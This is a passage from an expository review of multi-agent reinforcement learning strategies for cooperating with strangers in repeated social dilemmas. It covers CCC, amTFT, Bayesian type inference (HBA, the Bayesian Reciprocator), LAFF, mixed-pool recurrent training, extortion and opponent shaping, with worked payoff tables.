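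The settings q and α affect the agent's mistakes by determining the score below which it treats its partner as a defector. Suppose a cooperating agent receives 1 point per round with probability 0.8 if its partner cooperates and 0.4 if its partner defects. After 10 rounds, it expects 8 points with a cooperator and 4 with a defector. The 10th percentile of its scores with a cooperator is 6, so with q at 10 percent and α at 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 4 = 5.9. The agent therefore treats its partner as a defector if it has 5 points or fewer.

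The table gives the chance of each kind of mistake at a single check after 10 or 25 rounds, if the agent has cooperated until then.

| Setting | Cooperator judged a defector, 10 rounds | Defector missed, 10 rounds | Cooperator judged a defector, 25 rounds | Defector missed, 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 50%, α = 0.05 | 32% | 1% | 38% | under 0.1% |
| q = 10%, α = 0.05 | 3% | 17% | 5% | 0.4% |
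| q = 10%, α = 0.6 | 0.6% | 37% | under 0.1% | 15% |

Lowering q or raising α protects cooperators but makes missing a defector more likely. Extra rounds help most in the middle row, where the chance of missing a defector falls from 17 percent to 0.4 percent. Much like Rubinstein's margin, the allowance for bad luck shrinks relative to the expected total as the game goes on, from 2 points out of 8 after 10 rounds to 3 out of 20 after 25. The allowance from α does not shrink this way, so even in a longer game, a high α misses more defectors than a low one.

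An agent that checks at every step has many chances to make a mistake, so it is more likely to misjudge a cooperator at some point than the table shows. The mistake is often temporary, because playing selfishly against a cooperator raises the agent's total again. To avoid frequent switching, Peysakhovich and Lerer propose a variant with two thresholds. The agent turns selfish when its average falls below the lower threshold and cooperates again only when the average rises above the higher one.

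### Results in Fishery and Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents for Fishery with selfish rewards and with shared rewards, as they had done for amTFT. Hidden information made training harder because a player sees the same empty water after eating a young fish as after letting it swim across, although letting it cross is worth more to the pair. Methods that estimate the value of what a player sees failed to learn cooperation, so Peysakhovich and Lerer used a policy gradient method that does not need such estimates.

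With q at 10 percent and α at 0.05, most simulated games between cooperators stayed above the threshold, and most games with a defector soon fell below it. In 22 test pairings, CCC kept cooperating with pure cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from exploiting it fully. Peysakhovich and Lerer then held a tournament of 1,000-step games between agents that had not trained together. CCC did well with other CCC agents, lost little to defectors and gave its partners a reason to cooperate.

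CCC also works in games where nothing is hidden. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared it with amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma.

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Selfish policy | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

CCC did at least as well as amTFT on all three scores, without estimating the value of individual moves. Pong suits CCC because each goal by the partner immediately takes 2 points from the agent, so the agent's own score is nearly a record of the partner's behaviour. CCC also matched tit-for-tat strategies in Coins, where a stolen coin has the same immediate effect.

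### When losses are rare and large

Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed one rule of Pong. A goal still gained the scorer 1 point, but the other player now lost 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise lost nothing, so the expected loss was still 2 points per goal. They used the policies trained on ordinary Pong and ran games of 1,000 steps.

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
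| Cooperative policy | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Selfish policy | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

CCC's loss to a defector rose from 4.6 points to 12.2, and its partner now earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating. This may be because exploitation often showed up in the agent's own score late or not at all. A defector earned about 12 points per game against the cooperative policy, which means about 12 goals. In 28 percent of such games (0.9¹²), none of those goals would cost the agent anything, so an agent that watched only its own score would see no sign of exploitation. On average, the first loss would come with the tenth goal, when most of the game was over.

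Even when a 20-point loss occurs, it is ambiguous, because a cooperator's accidental goal can also cause one. A much longer game would solve both problems. Over 50 goals, for instance, the chance of no loss is only 0.5 percent. But an agent that plays only once may run out of time before it can tell whether its partner is defecting or scored by accident.

The new rule has less effect on amTFT because amTFT estimates the partner's expected gain, and a goal still always gives the partner 1 point. The rule did hurt amTFT, though, and two amTFT agents averaged −3.6 points each, compared with −0.2 for two CCC agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that amTFT needs larger batches because rare losses of 20 points make the averages in its simulations less reliable.

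### Judging outcomes or choices

Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference between the two methods with a dice version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), the first player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll. On the selfish die, four faces gave the roller everything, one gave an even split, and one gave everything to the other player. The second die favoured an even split, and the third favoured giving everything to the other player. Any die could produce any of the three results.

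An agent using CCC would judge the roller by the money received, so it would treat someone who chose the fair die and was unlucky as selfish, and a third of those who chose the selfish die as fair. An agent using a method like amTFT would judge the choice of die. The selfish die earns its roller $7.50 on average, compared with $5 from an even split, so the debit for choosing it would be about $2.50 whatever the result.

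People in the experiment responded to both the result and the first player's choice of die, but gave more weight to the result. The second player could raise or lower the first player's money by up to $9 at no personal cost. Of 30 second players, 11 responded only to the result, 14 to both the result and the choice of die, and none only to the choice. The other five gave the same response in every case. On average, a selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 relative to a fair one, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 relative to choosing the fair one.

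Cushman and colleagues suggest that such responses may come from habits that make sense in longer relationships. Punishing an accident can teach the other person to be more careful, and results are harder to fake than intentions. An artificial agent that plays with people may therefore be punished for its accidents.

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, found a different pattern in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that lasted eight rounds on average. The computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. When players could see what their partner had meant to do, more than two thirds used strategies that ignored the actual result, and cooperation rose to the level of games without errors. In the version with the smaller benefit from cooperation, always defecting was the only equilibrium if intentions were hidden, but cooperation was also an equilibrium if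 players could see them.

A long single play is more like these repeated games than like one roll of a die. The agent needs to predict what its partner will do in the remaining rounds, and *To Punish or to Leave* argues that intentions are presumably a better guide to this than accidental results. So when the agent can see its partner's moves and estimate their effects well, it should judge the moves rather than the results. This matters most if the play is short or the rewards vary a lot.

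The agent has to rely on its own results when its partner's moves are hidden or their effects are too hard to predict. This works best when rewards are small and frequent. A purchasing agent rewarded only with the value of the signed contract could not use CCC during the negotiation, because its running total would stay at zero until it was too late to respond. It would have to judge the supplier's offers instead. The same agent could use CCC to manage a year of weekly deliveries from a supplier whose factory it cannot inspect.

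Sometimes the agent can observe its partner only by giving up some of its payoff. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models players who check their partner's moves only occasionally once they trust the partner enough. They give up less payoff than they would by checking constantly, and in the model this strategy promotes cooperation most when the temptation to defect is large. Messages can also help an agent tell mistakes from exploitation. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), one kind of language-model agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09 without communication and 0.22 with it. The messages helped because these agents were honest about their next moves, but a stranger may not be.

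## Working out the partner's type during play

amTFT and CCC each reduce the partner's behaviour to a running total and respond in the same way to every partner whose total crosses the threshold. An agent with a list of possible types can instead use the partner's moves to work out which type it faces, then choose its actions to suit that type.

### Updating by Bayes' rule

The agent starts from a prior. After each move, it multiplies the probability of every type by the chance that this type would have made that move. For two players, *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) gives the resulting belief as

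Pr(θ | H) = η · P(θ) · π(b₁ | H₁, θ) · π(b₂ | H₂, θ) · … · π(bₜ | Hₜ, θ)

Here P(θ) is the prior probability of type θ, and bₜ is the partner's move in round t. The term π(bₜ | Hₜ, θ) is the probability that type θ would make this move after the earlier rounds Hₜ. The constant η makes the probabilities of all types add up to 1.

In the table below, the partner is equally likely to be any of four types, and each type plays the opposite of its intended move 5 percent of the time. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

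| Round | Agent | Partner | Pure cooperator | Pure defector | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | C | C | 33% | 2% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | D | C | 33% | 0.1% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | C | D | 3% | 0.1% | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | C | C | 5% | under 0.1% | 90% | 5% |

The partner's cooperation in round 1 almost rules out a pure defector. The other three types all cooperate with an agent that cooperates, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting, which it does in round 2. The partner defects in response in round 3, which makes a pure cooperator unlikely, and its return to cooperation in round 4 suggests tit-for-tat.

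### Choosing actions from the beliefs

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, turn such beliefs into a complete method called Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination (HBA). The designer supplies a list of types, each a program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for every action. The agent updates its beliefs after each move and then picks the action a with the highest expected total reward:

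E(a | H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) · Σ_b π(b | H, θ) · [u(a, b) + max E(a′ | H, a, b)]

The inner sum runs over the partner's possible replies b, and u(a, b) is the agent's reward in this round. The last term is the value of the agent's best next action a′ after a and b are added to the history.

In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), the agent also updates its beliefs along every imagined continuation of the game. The value of an action then includes the benefit of learning from the partner's reply, so the agent needs no separate rule for when to experiment. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's formula leaves this benefit out because it holds the current beliefs fixed while the agent looks ahead.

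Looking ahead is expensive. Each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds have about a million continuations and 100 rounds have about 10⁶⁰. In larger games, the agent has to sample continuations instead of checking them all. (It can also learn the inference through training, without calculating any probabilities during play.)

Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA in 78 repeated games with two actions per player. They gave it a list of ten types that always included the true one. HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases it took fewer than 20.

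The prior still affected the agent's reward long after that. Different priors led to different first moves, and the partner adapted to those moves before the agent had identified the partner's type. A prior that put more weight on types from which the agent could earn a lot tended to raise the agent's own reward. A prior that put more weight on types that would earn a lot for the partner tended to raise the partner's reward and the joint total.

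### When a test pays

As described earlier, the testing agent defects in round 1, cooperates in round 2 if the partner cooperated in round 1, and then exploits any partner who did not retaliate. The table compares it with plain tit-for-tat over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Partner | Tit-for-tat earns | Testing agent earns | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | 30 | 5 + 3 + 8 × 5 = 48 | 18 |
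| Pure defector | 9 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 5 + 0 + 8 × 3 = 29 | −1 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 5 + 0 + 0 + 7 × 1 = 12 | −18 |

If these types have shares c, d, t and g, the test pays when

18c + d > t + 18g

In a game of n rounds, the test is worthwhile when 2(n − 1)(c − g) > t − d. In a long game, this roughly means that pure cooperators must outnumber grim-trigger players. Extra rounds do not make the test safer, because they increase the possible loss as much as the possible gain.

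An agent that plans exactly would also defect in the last round, when no partner can retaliate. This raises the reward it gets from a cooperative partner without testing to 32 points, so testing now gains only 16 points with a pure cooperator and loses 20 with grim trigger. The condition for testing to be worthwhile becomes 16c + d > t + 20g.

The earlier example population had 20 percent pure cooperators, 30 percent pure defectors and 50 percent conditional cooperators. By the first condition, testing raises the agent's expected score there if fewer than 40 percent of the conditional cooperators play grim trigger. Human populations are less favourable. With the shares Dal Bó and Fréchette found in games averaging ten rounds, where grim-trigger players far outnumbered pure cooperators, testing would lose about 3 points per game.

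The agent can repair the damage with tit-for-tat but not with grim trigger, so a 5 percent share of grim-trigger players reduces its average payoff as much as a 90 percent share of tit-for-tat players. It cannot learn beforehand which of the two it would provoke, so whether to test depends entirely on its prior.

A test that isn't worth making in round 1 isn't worth making later either. If the agent tests in round 6 instead of round 1, it gains 8 points with a pure cooperator and loses 8 with grim trigger, but the relative chances of meeting them are unchanged.

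An irreversible test can also produce information that the agent can no longer use. In an example by Albrecht and colleagues, the partner cooperates as long as the agent does. When the agent defects, the partner switches to permanent defection with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, and the agent does not know which. If the agent defects and the partner switches, the odds are now 5 to 1 that the probability was 0.5. But the partner will defect for the rest of the game either way, so knowing which probability it had has no value.

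### When the true type is not on the list

Suppose the list contains only a pure cooperator, a pure defector and tit-for-tat, but the partner cooperates for eight rounds and defects in the last two. If the agent cooperates throughout, round 1 eliminates the pure defector and round 9 eliminates the other two. Every type then has probability zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Allowing for a 5 percent error rate avoids the division, but the agent still mistakenly treats the defection in round 9 as a slip and expects cooperation in round 10 with 95 percent probability. A type can have a probability near 1 and still describe the partner badly because, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, the beliefs only compare the listed types with each other.

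Albrecht and Ramamoorthy reduce the problem by adding the probabilities of the partner's moves instead of multiplying them, with more weight on recent moves. A type's probability can then recover after a move that type would never have made, which also helps if the partner switches between types. But the agent may never become confident about the partner's type. Suppose the partner always cooperates, and the list contains a pure cooperator and a player who cooperates at random half the time. Multiplying gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the pure cooperator after ten rounds, whereas adding gives 2 to 1 however long the game lasts.

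Albrecht and colleagues also developed a statistical test of whether the assumed type is correct. The agent simulates what that type would have done in the same situations, and rejects it if the partner's real moves fit it much less well than the simulated ones. The agent can then switch to a safe strategy.

But any such test needs enough moves. Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate at random in 80 percent of rounds, but the true figure is 50 percent. If the agent rejects this type after seven or more defections in 16 rounds, it catches the error 77 percent of the time and rejects a correct type 3 percent of the time. A ten-round game is too short for this test.

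A wrong list can still be useful if it is close enough. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated a food-gathering game with three players and left all the true types off the agent's list. Some partners could not see as far as the listed types, and others learned as they played. HBA still earned more than twice as much per step as three algorithms that learned without a list, and more than three times as much when it gave recent moves more weight.

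They also tested HBA with visitors to a science exhibition, 186 of whom played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 20 rounds. The list had five types, all of which could cooperate. For comparison, the visitors also played against an algorithm that learned how often they cooperated after each outcome. The two algorithms earned about the same, but the joint total was higher with HBA, so most of the extra went to the visitors. In 28 percent of HBA's games, both players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the other algorithm.

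According to HBA's estimates, the visitors switched between types about every five rounds. If so, an agent that looks for one fixed type may be wrong about people even when its list of types includes every rule they use.

### Inferring what the partner values

A designer can avoid listing rules of behaviour by defining types according to what they value. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent of this kind called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values another player's reward in proportion to its belief that the other player has the same values:

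Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ · Rⱼ

Rᵢ is the agent's own reward, Rⱼ is the reward of player j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability the agent assigns to player j being a reciprocator too. A selfish player values only its own reward, and an altruist values everyone's equally. The reciprocator initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the other player being a reciprocator and divides the rest equally among the other types.

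In one example, a player can give up 1 point so that the other player gets 3, or keep the point. A reciprocator gives if 3B is greater than 1, where B is the probability it assigns to its partner reciprocating, so B must be more than one third. Its prior is 0.5, so it starts by giving.

To interpret the partner's moves, the reciprocator has to consider what the partner believes about it. A partner who keeps the point may be selfish, or may be a reciprocator who has lost trust. Estimating what the partner thinks the reciprocator thinks, and so on, could go on forever. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that both players have seen the same moves and know it. The reciprocator can then use one shared set of beliefs, the ones an outside observer would form.

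The next table shows two reciprocators, Bob and Alice, taking turns. The other possible types are a selfish player and an altruist. Players make mistakes on 2.5 percent of moves, and Bob's first move is a mistake.

| Move | Belief that Bob is a reciprocator | Belief that Alice is a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| Bob keeps by mistake | 5% | 50% |
| Alice keeps | 5% | 66% |
| Bob gives | 50% | 66% |
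| Alice gives | 50% | 98% |

Alice's refusal raises Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator, because a reciprocator would have refused after his move and an altruist would not. He therefore gives on his next turn, which restores her trust. Two copies of amTFT with a threshold of zero would have kept punishing each other.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the reciprocator in randomly generated games in which a player could give up various amounts to help one or two others, or do nothing. Its beliefs about selfish partners became accurate after a few interactions. Altruists were harder to tell from reciprocators because both start by cooperating.

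Varying the stakes can help to distinguish altruists from reciprocators without provoking them. If a player must give up 2 points for its partner to gain 3, an altruist will do so, but a reciprocator that is only 50 percent sure its partner is also a reciprocator will not. Once a reciprocator recognises that its partner is an altruist, it stops giving, because it values only other reciprocators.

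The main experiments simulated evolution in populations of ten players, made up of reciprocators, selfish players and altruists. In each generation, one player copied another, usually one with a high reward, or occasionally switched to a random type. Selfish players dominated when each pair interacted fewer than three times per generation, but reciprocators were the most common type with three or more interactions. With nine interactions, reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30 percent of moves were mistakes.

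Reciprocators could also succeed when no pair met twice, if enough players observed each interaction. When every interaction was public, they tolerated mistaken moves in more than 20 percent of cases, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5 percent of moves. Misperception undermines the assumption that everyone has seen the same thing. An agent playing once with a stranger has no public record of past interactions to use.

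In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players in which the reciprocator competed with familiar rules such as tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and constant defection. The reciprocator was the most common strategy for nearly all the combinations of game length, error rate and payoffs they tried. Cooperation among the simpler rules broke down when more than 10 percent of moves were mistakes, but the reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate. The best simple rule also depended on whether players moved simultaneously or in turn, while the reciprocator needed no adjustment.

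These results are strong evidence that inference helps when moves are noisy, but weaker evidence that it helps with strangers. The reciprocator's prior covered exactly the types in each simulation, so it never met a type outside that prior. As a strategy spreads through a population, it also meets more copies of itself, which share its model of other players.

The selfish players maximised only the reward from the current interaction. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. But a selfish partner who plans ahead, like the one in the model by Kreps and colleagues, could adopt it until shortly before the end of the game. The reciprocator would have no warning. It would not plan a test of its partner either, because it also looks only at the current interaction.

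### Guarantees that do not depend on the prior

Some researchers have looked for strategies whose guarantees hold for any prior over partner types. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with every possible partner, so a guarantee of high reward has to be limited to a specified set of partners.

Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three criteria, which later work calls targeted optimality, compatibility and safety:

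- **Targeted optimality:** against any partner in a chosen class, the agent's average reward comes close to that of a best response.
- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, its average reward comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
- **Safety:** against anyone else, its average reward comes close to its security value or exceeds it.

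Their first algorithm met these criteria for partners who use the same action probabilities in every round. *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) extended the class to partners who respond to a limited number of recent rounds, such as those playing tit-for-tat.

Whether compatible agents must cooperate depends on how compatibility is defined. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) defines it using the equilibria of a single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection, so two agents that always defect are compatible by this definition. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) instead requires an outcome where neither player could do better without the other doing worse, which rules out permanent mutual defection.

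Targeted optimality also has a limit. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) cites Powers and Shoham's observation that no algorithm can guarantee a best response if the partner may be either a pure cooperator or a grim-trigger player. The agent would have to defect to find out whether its partner is a pure cooperator, but a single defection would make a grim-trigger player defect for the rest of the game.

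DiGiovanni and Tewari add a requirement that partners not profit from bullying the agent. Their algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), has four sub-strategies. The table shows what each would do in the Prisoner's Dilemma if LAFF could punish for up to ten rounds.

| Sub-strategy | Behaviour | Target reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | Learns a best response by trial and error | 4.2, then 3, then 1 |
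| Bully leader | Cooperates in 40% of rounds and punishes any defection | 4.2 |
| Egalitarian leader | Cooperates and punishes a defection for two rounds | 3 |
| Safe player | Always defects | 1 |

The bully's target is the most it can demand from a partner who responds rationally. A partner that always cooperates gets 3 points in 40 percent of rounds, or an average of 1.2 per round. Over ten rounds, this is 2 points more than it would get under punishment, the same amount it could gain by defecting once.

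LAFF starts as a follower with the highest target. If its average reward falls clearly short, it switches to the bully leader, then to a follower with a lower target, then to the egalitarian leader, and so on down to the safe player. While following, it also checks whether it is getting at least a fair reward, which in the experiments was the egalitarian target. If not, it switches to the egalitarian leader.

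DiGiovanni and Tewari compared eight algorithms in 11 games with rewards between 0 and 1. Against a bully, an ordinary learning agent gave in and earned 0.68 per round, while the bully earned 0.85. LAFF earned only 0.55 but held the bully to 0.61. If two developers both chose LAFF, neither could gain by switching to another of the eight algorithms.

LAFF lost 0.13 per round by refusing to give in. A developer may gain from this policy if others know about it and therefore choose less aggressive agents. But in a single play against a bully that cannot change its strategy, the agent only loses by refusing.

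An agent can meet some of these guarantees in a short play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates until the partner's first defection and then always defects never ends more than 1 point below its security value. Two copies of this agent cooperate from the first round if neither makes a mistake. An agent can also achieve targeted optimality against a short list of forgiving types, as the testing example shows, but learning a best response to an unfamiliar partner takes much longer.

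DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so halving the bound on average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds. Even with a two-round memory, the follower has to distinguish 1,024 situations with two actions in each. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 2,000 rounds. DiGiovanni and Tewari ran their experiments for 200,000 rounds, and in three of the 11 games LAFF's regret against some partners was still growing steadily. They suggest LAFF may need even longer.

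The guarantee also requires that partners with limited memory have some chance of taking every action in every situation, so that no mistake is permanent. Strict grim trigger does not qualify, but a version that plays the opposite of its intended move 1 percent of the time does. An agent that provoked this partner and then cooperated would wait 100 rounds on average for the partner to cooperate again, which is as long as an entire play here.

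## Training against a mixed pool of partners

HBA needs a hand-written list of types and a way to look ahead through a huge number of continuations of the game. A designer can avoid both by training a neural network with a memory against many different partners, without telling it which partner it has. The network gets more reward if it can identify its partner from the moves, so it can learn to do this during training.

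One common network of this kind is the gated recurrent unit (GRU). After every round, it takes in the latest moves and updates a list of numbers that summarises the play so far, from which it computes the probability of each action. Its weights stay fixed during play, but the changing summary lets the same network cooperate with one partner and defect against another, an ability called in-context adaptation.

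The training pool takes the place of the prior, so its mix of partners determines whether the network learns to test them.

### Cooperation in a mixed pool

Weis and colleagues trained such networks in the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point per round and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Each network played half of its games against another network that was also learning, and half against fixed partners whose five cooperation probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1.

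They used two learning algorithms:

- **Advantage actor-critic (A2C)** is a standard method. The network learns to predict how much reward is still to come, and makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than predicted.
- **Predictive policy improvement (PPI)** is their own method. The network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the action that earns more. It then retrains on the resulting games, so the shift becomes part of its predictions about itself.

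For PPI, the probability of an action a after history x is

π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a))

where p is the network's prediction of its own move, Q is the simulated reward and β sets the size of the shift. If the network expects to cooperate half the time and βQ is 0.2 higher for cooperation, the agent cooperates with probability 0.55. The PPI network first trained on 200,000 games between random fixed players. It then went through 30 cycles of playing and retraining, with 20,000 new games in each.

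With both algorithms, the learners ended up cooperating with each other, on average over ten training runs. The fixed partners alone would not have taught them to cooperate. With these payoffs, always cooperating earns an agent more in a long game than always defecting against only about 7 percent of random five-number partners. Selfish learners that train only with each other also usually learn to defect.

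To find out why the combination worked, Weis and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time. In one variant, they identified each network's partner at the start of a game by giving the network a fixed partner's five probabilities, or a row of zeros if the partner was a learner. In another, they removed the fixed partners. The learners ended in mutual defection in both variants.

The first result makes sense because a network given a label identifying its partner as a learner can use a separate policy for learners. It then doesn't need to track what its partner does, and is effectively back in self-play. Without the label, it has to start every game the same way and adjust to its partner's moves.

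The second result is less clear for PPI, because Weis and colleagues also replaced its initial training games with sequences of random moves, so either change could have caused the defection. But A2C has no such initial training, and it also ended in defection without the fixed partners.

### Extortion

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by a process that begins with extortion. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, using a strategy that looks only at the previous round. An extortioner uses this to claim a larger share of any gain over mutual defection:

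agent's average − P = χ · (partner's average − P)

Here P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ > 1 is the extortion factor. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that χ = 1 gives tit-for-tat.

In Weis and colleagues' version of the game, P is 0. The following strategy has χ = 3, so it always earns three times as much as its partner in the long run. It cooperates with probability

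- 0.8 after both players cooperated;
- 0.3 after only it cooperated;
- 0.5 after only its partner cooperated;
- 0 after both defected.

| How often the partner cooperates | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time, at random | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Always | 1.29 | 0.43 |

A partner that adapts to this strategy will learn to always cooperate, because that earns it the most. But it then gets less than half a point per round, compared with 1 point under mutual cooperation, while the extortioner gets more than 1.

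People can be extorted too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

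### From extortion to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) described how extortion can lead to cooperation. They trained two kinds of agent. Naive learners see only the current game and update their weights between games. Learning-aware agents see a long series of games with the same partner, so they can notice how their own moves change its later behaviour.

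Even learning-aware agents that started by always defecting learned to extort naive learners. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. A group containing both kinds of agent also learned to cooperate, but a group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other.

The example strategy above shows why two extortioners might become more cooperative. Two copies of it will sooner or later both defect in the same round, and then neither ever cooperates again, so both average 0 in the long run. If one switched to always cooperating, it would earn 0.43 instead. In a mixed group, the naive learners also keep rewarding extortion, which pulls the agents away from constant defection. Meulemans and colleagues attribute the stable cooperation to the balance between these two pressures.

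Weis and colleagues argue that a network that adapts within a game can take the place of the naive learner. It can be extorted within a single game, without any change to its weights. They tested this explanation in steps:

1. They trained a PPI network only against random fixed partners. As described earlier, it learned to find the best response to its partner within a game.
2. They froze this network's weights and trained a new network against it. The newcomer learned to extort it, using its tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
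3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and training then reinforced this behaviour.

In the full mixed pool, all of this happened during the same training. Partway through training, the networks opened their games by trying to extort their partners. When both players were learners, this extortion led to more cooperation later in the game. A network mostly defected if it recognised a fixed partner that did not behave much like tit-for-tat.

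The evidence for the third step is weaker with A2C. Weis and colleagues ran that experiment five times, and some pairs moved towards cooperation but later fell back into mutual defection. The researchers attributed this to unstable training. The A2C newcomer in the second step also behaved irregularly, as if it had found particular weaknesses in the frozen network rather than a regular form of extortion.

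### Meeting a stranger

The fixed partners in these tests all belong to the five-number family used in training, so the tests do not include partners with longer memories or a planned defection in the final round. The learners that cooperated had trained together, so their result is closer to a SelfMatch score than to a score with a separately trained partner.

The pool can also teach habits that work badly with strangers. Partners close to grim trigger almost never occur among random five-number partners, so training does little to discourage an early defection. A network that opened by trying to extort a strict grim-trigger player could lose almost all of the 100 points available from mutual cooperation. Because the networks learn to best-respond, they will also tend to exploit pure cooperators.

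The ability to adapt is a weakness if the partner has trained against the agent. In the second step, the newcomer earned about 0.9 points per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. If one player averages 1.25 in this game, the other can average at most 0.5. By contrast, the selfish newcomer that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained against amTFT in Coins learned to cooperate.

A stranger that plays only once cannot normally prepare like this. But if many manufacturers use the same purchasing agent, a supplier could obtain a copy and practice against it. The frozen network had trained only with fixed partners, so the experiment does not show how well networks trained with the full mixed pool would resist such a supplier.

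An agent can defend itself against an extortioner by refusing to adapt. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation in an extortioner that is still learning. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, however, the agent gives up the gains from complying without influencing the extortioner. LAFF has the same problem when it faces a bully that cannot change its strategy.

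Weis and colleagues fix the game at 100 rounds, which they treat as a good approximation of an endless game for their small networks. A larger network might learn to count the rounds, and backward induction could then undermine cooperation.

### Steering a partner's learning

Meulemans and colleagues built on a line of research called opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. The best-known early method is LOLA, from the 2017 paper *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward given its own weights θ₁ and its partner's weights θ₂. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

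V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change the partner is about to make to its weights. This change depends on θ₁. If the agent retaliates more often, defection earns the partner less, so the partner's next update makes it more cooperative. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the researchers were surprised when their agents discovered tit-for-tat in this way.

LOLA can also look several updates ahead. Meulemans and colleagues found that looking a few updates ahead led to cooperation, but looking many ahead led to low rewards. They explain that LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts with the other agent's current weights. This learner still resembles the other agent, which is itself trying to shape its partner, after a few simulated updates, but after many it has become an ordinary naive learner, which is best treated by extorting it. Two agents trained with many look-ahead steps therefore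 try to extort each other. When Meulemans and colleagues paired one of these agents with a new naive learner, the agent extorted the learner.

A later method, model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), learns from experience how to influence a partner over many games, without a model of how the partner learns. It discovered extortion on its own. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a shaping agent averaged 3.96 points per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma while its learning partner averaged 0.1, less than the 1 point each would have received from mutual defection.

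An agent can steer a partner during a single play only if the partner learns during that play. LOLA's prediction is wrong if the partner's weights are fixed, because Δθ₂ is then zero. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) points out that M-FOS has to interact repeatedly with a specific partner and reset that partner's learning several times. But an agent can steer a partner within one play if the partner is a network that adapts in context.

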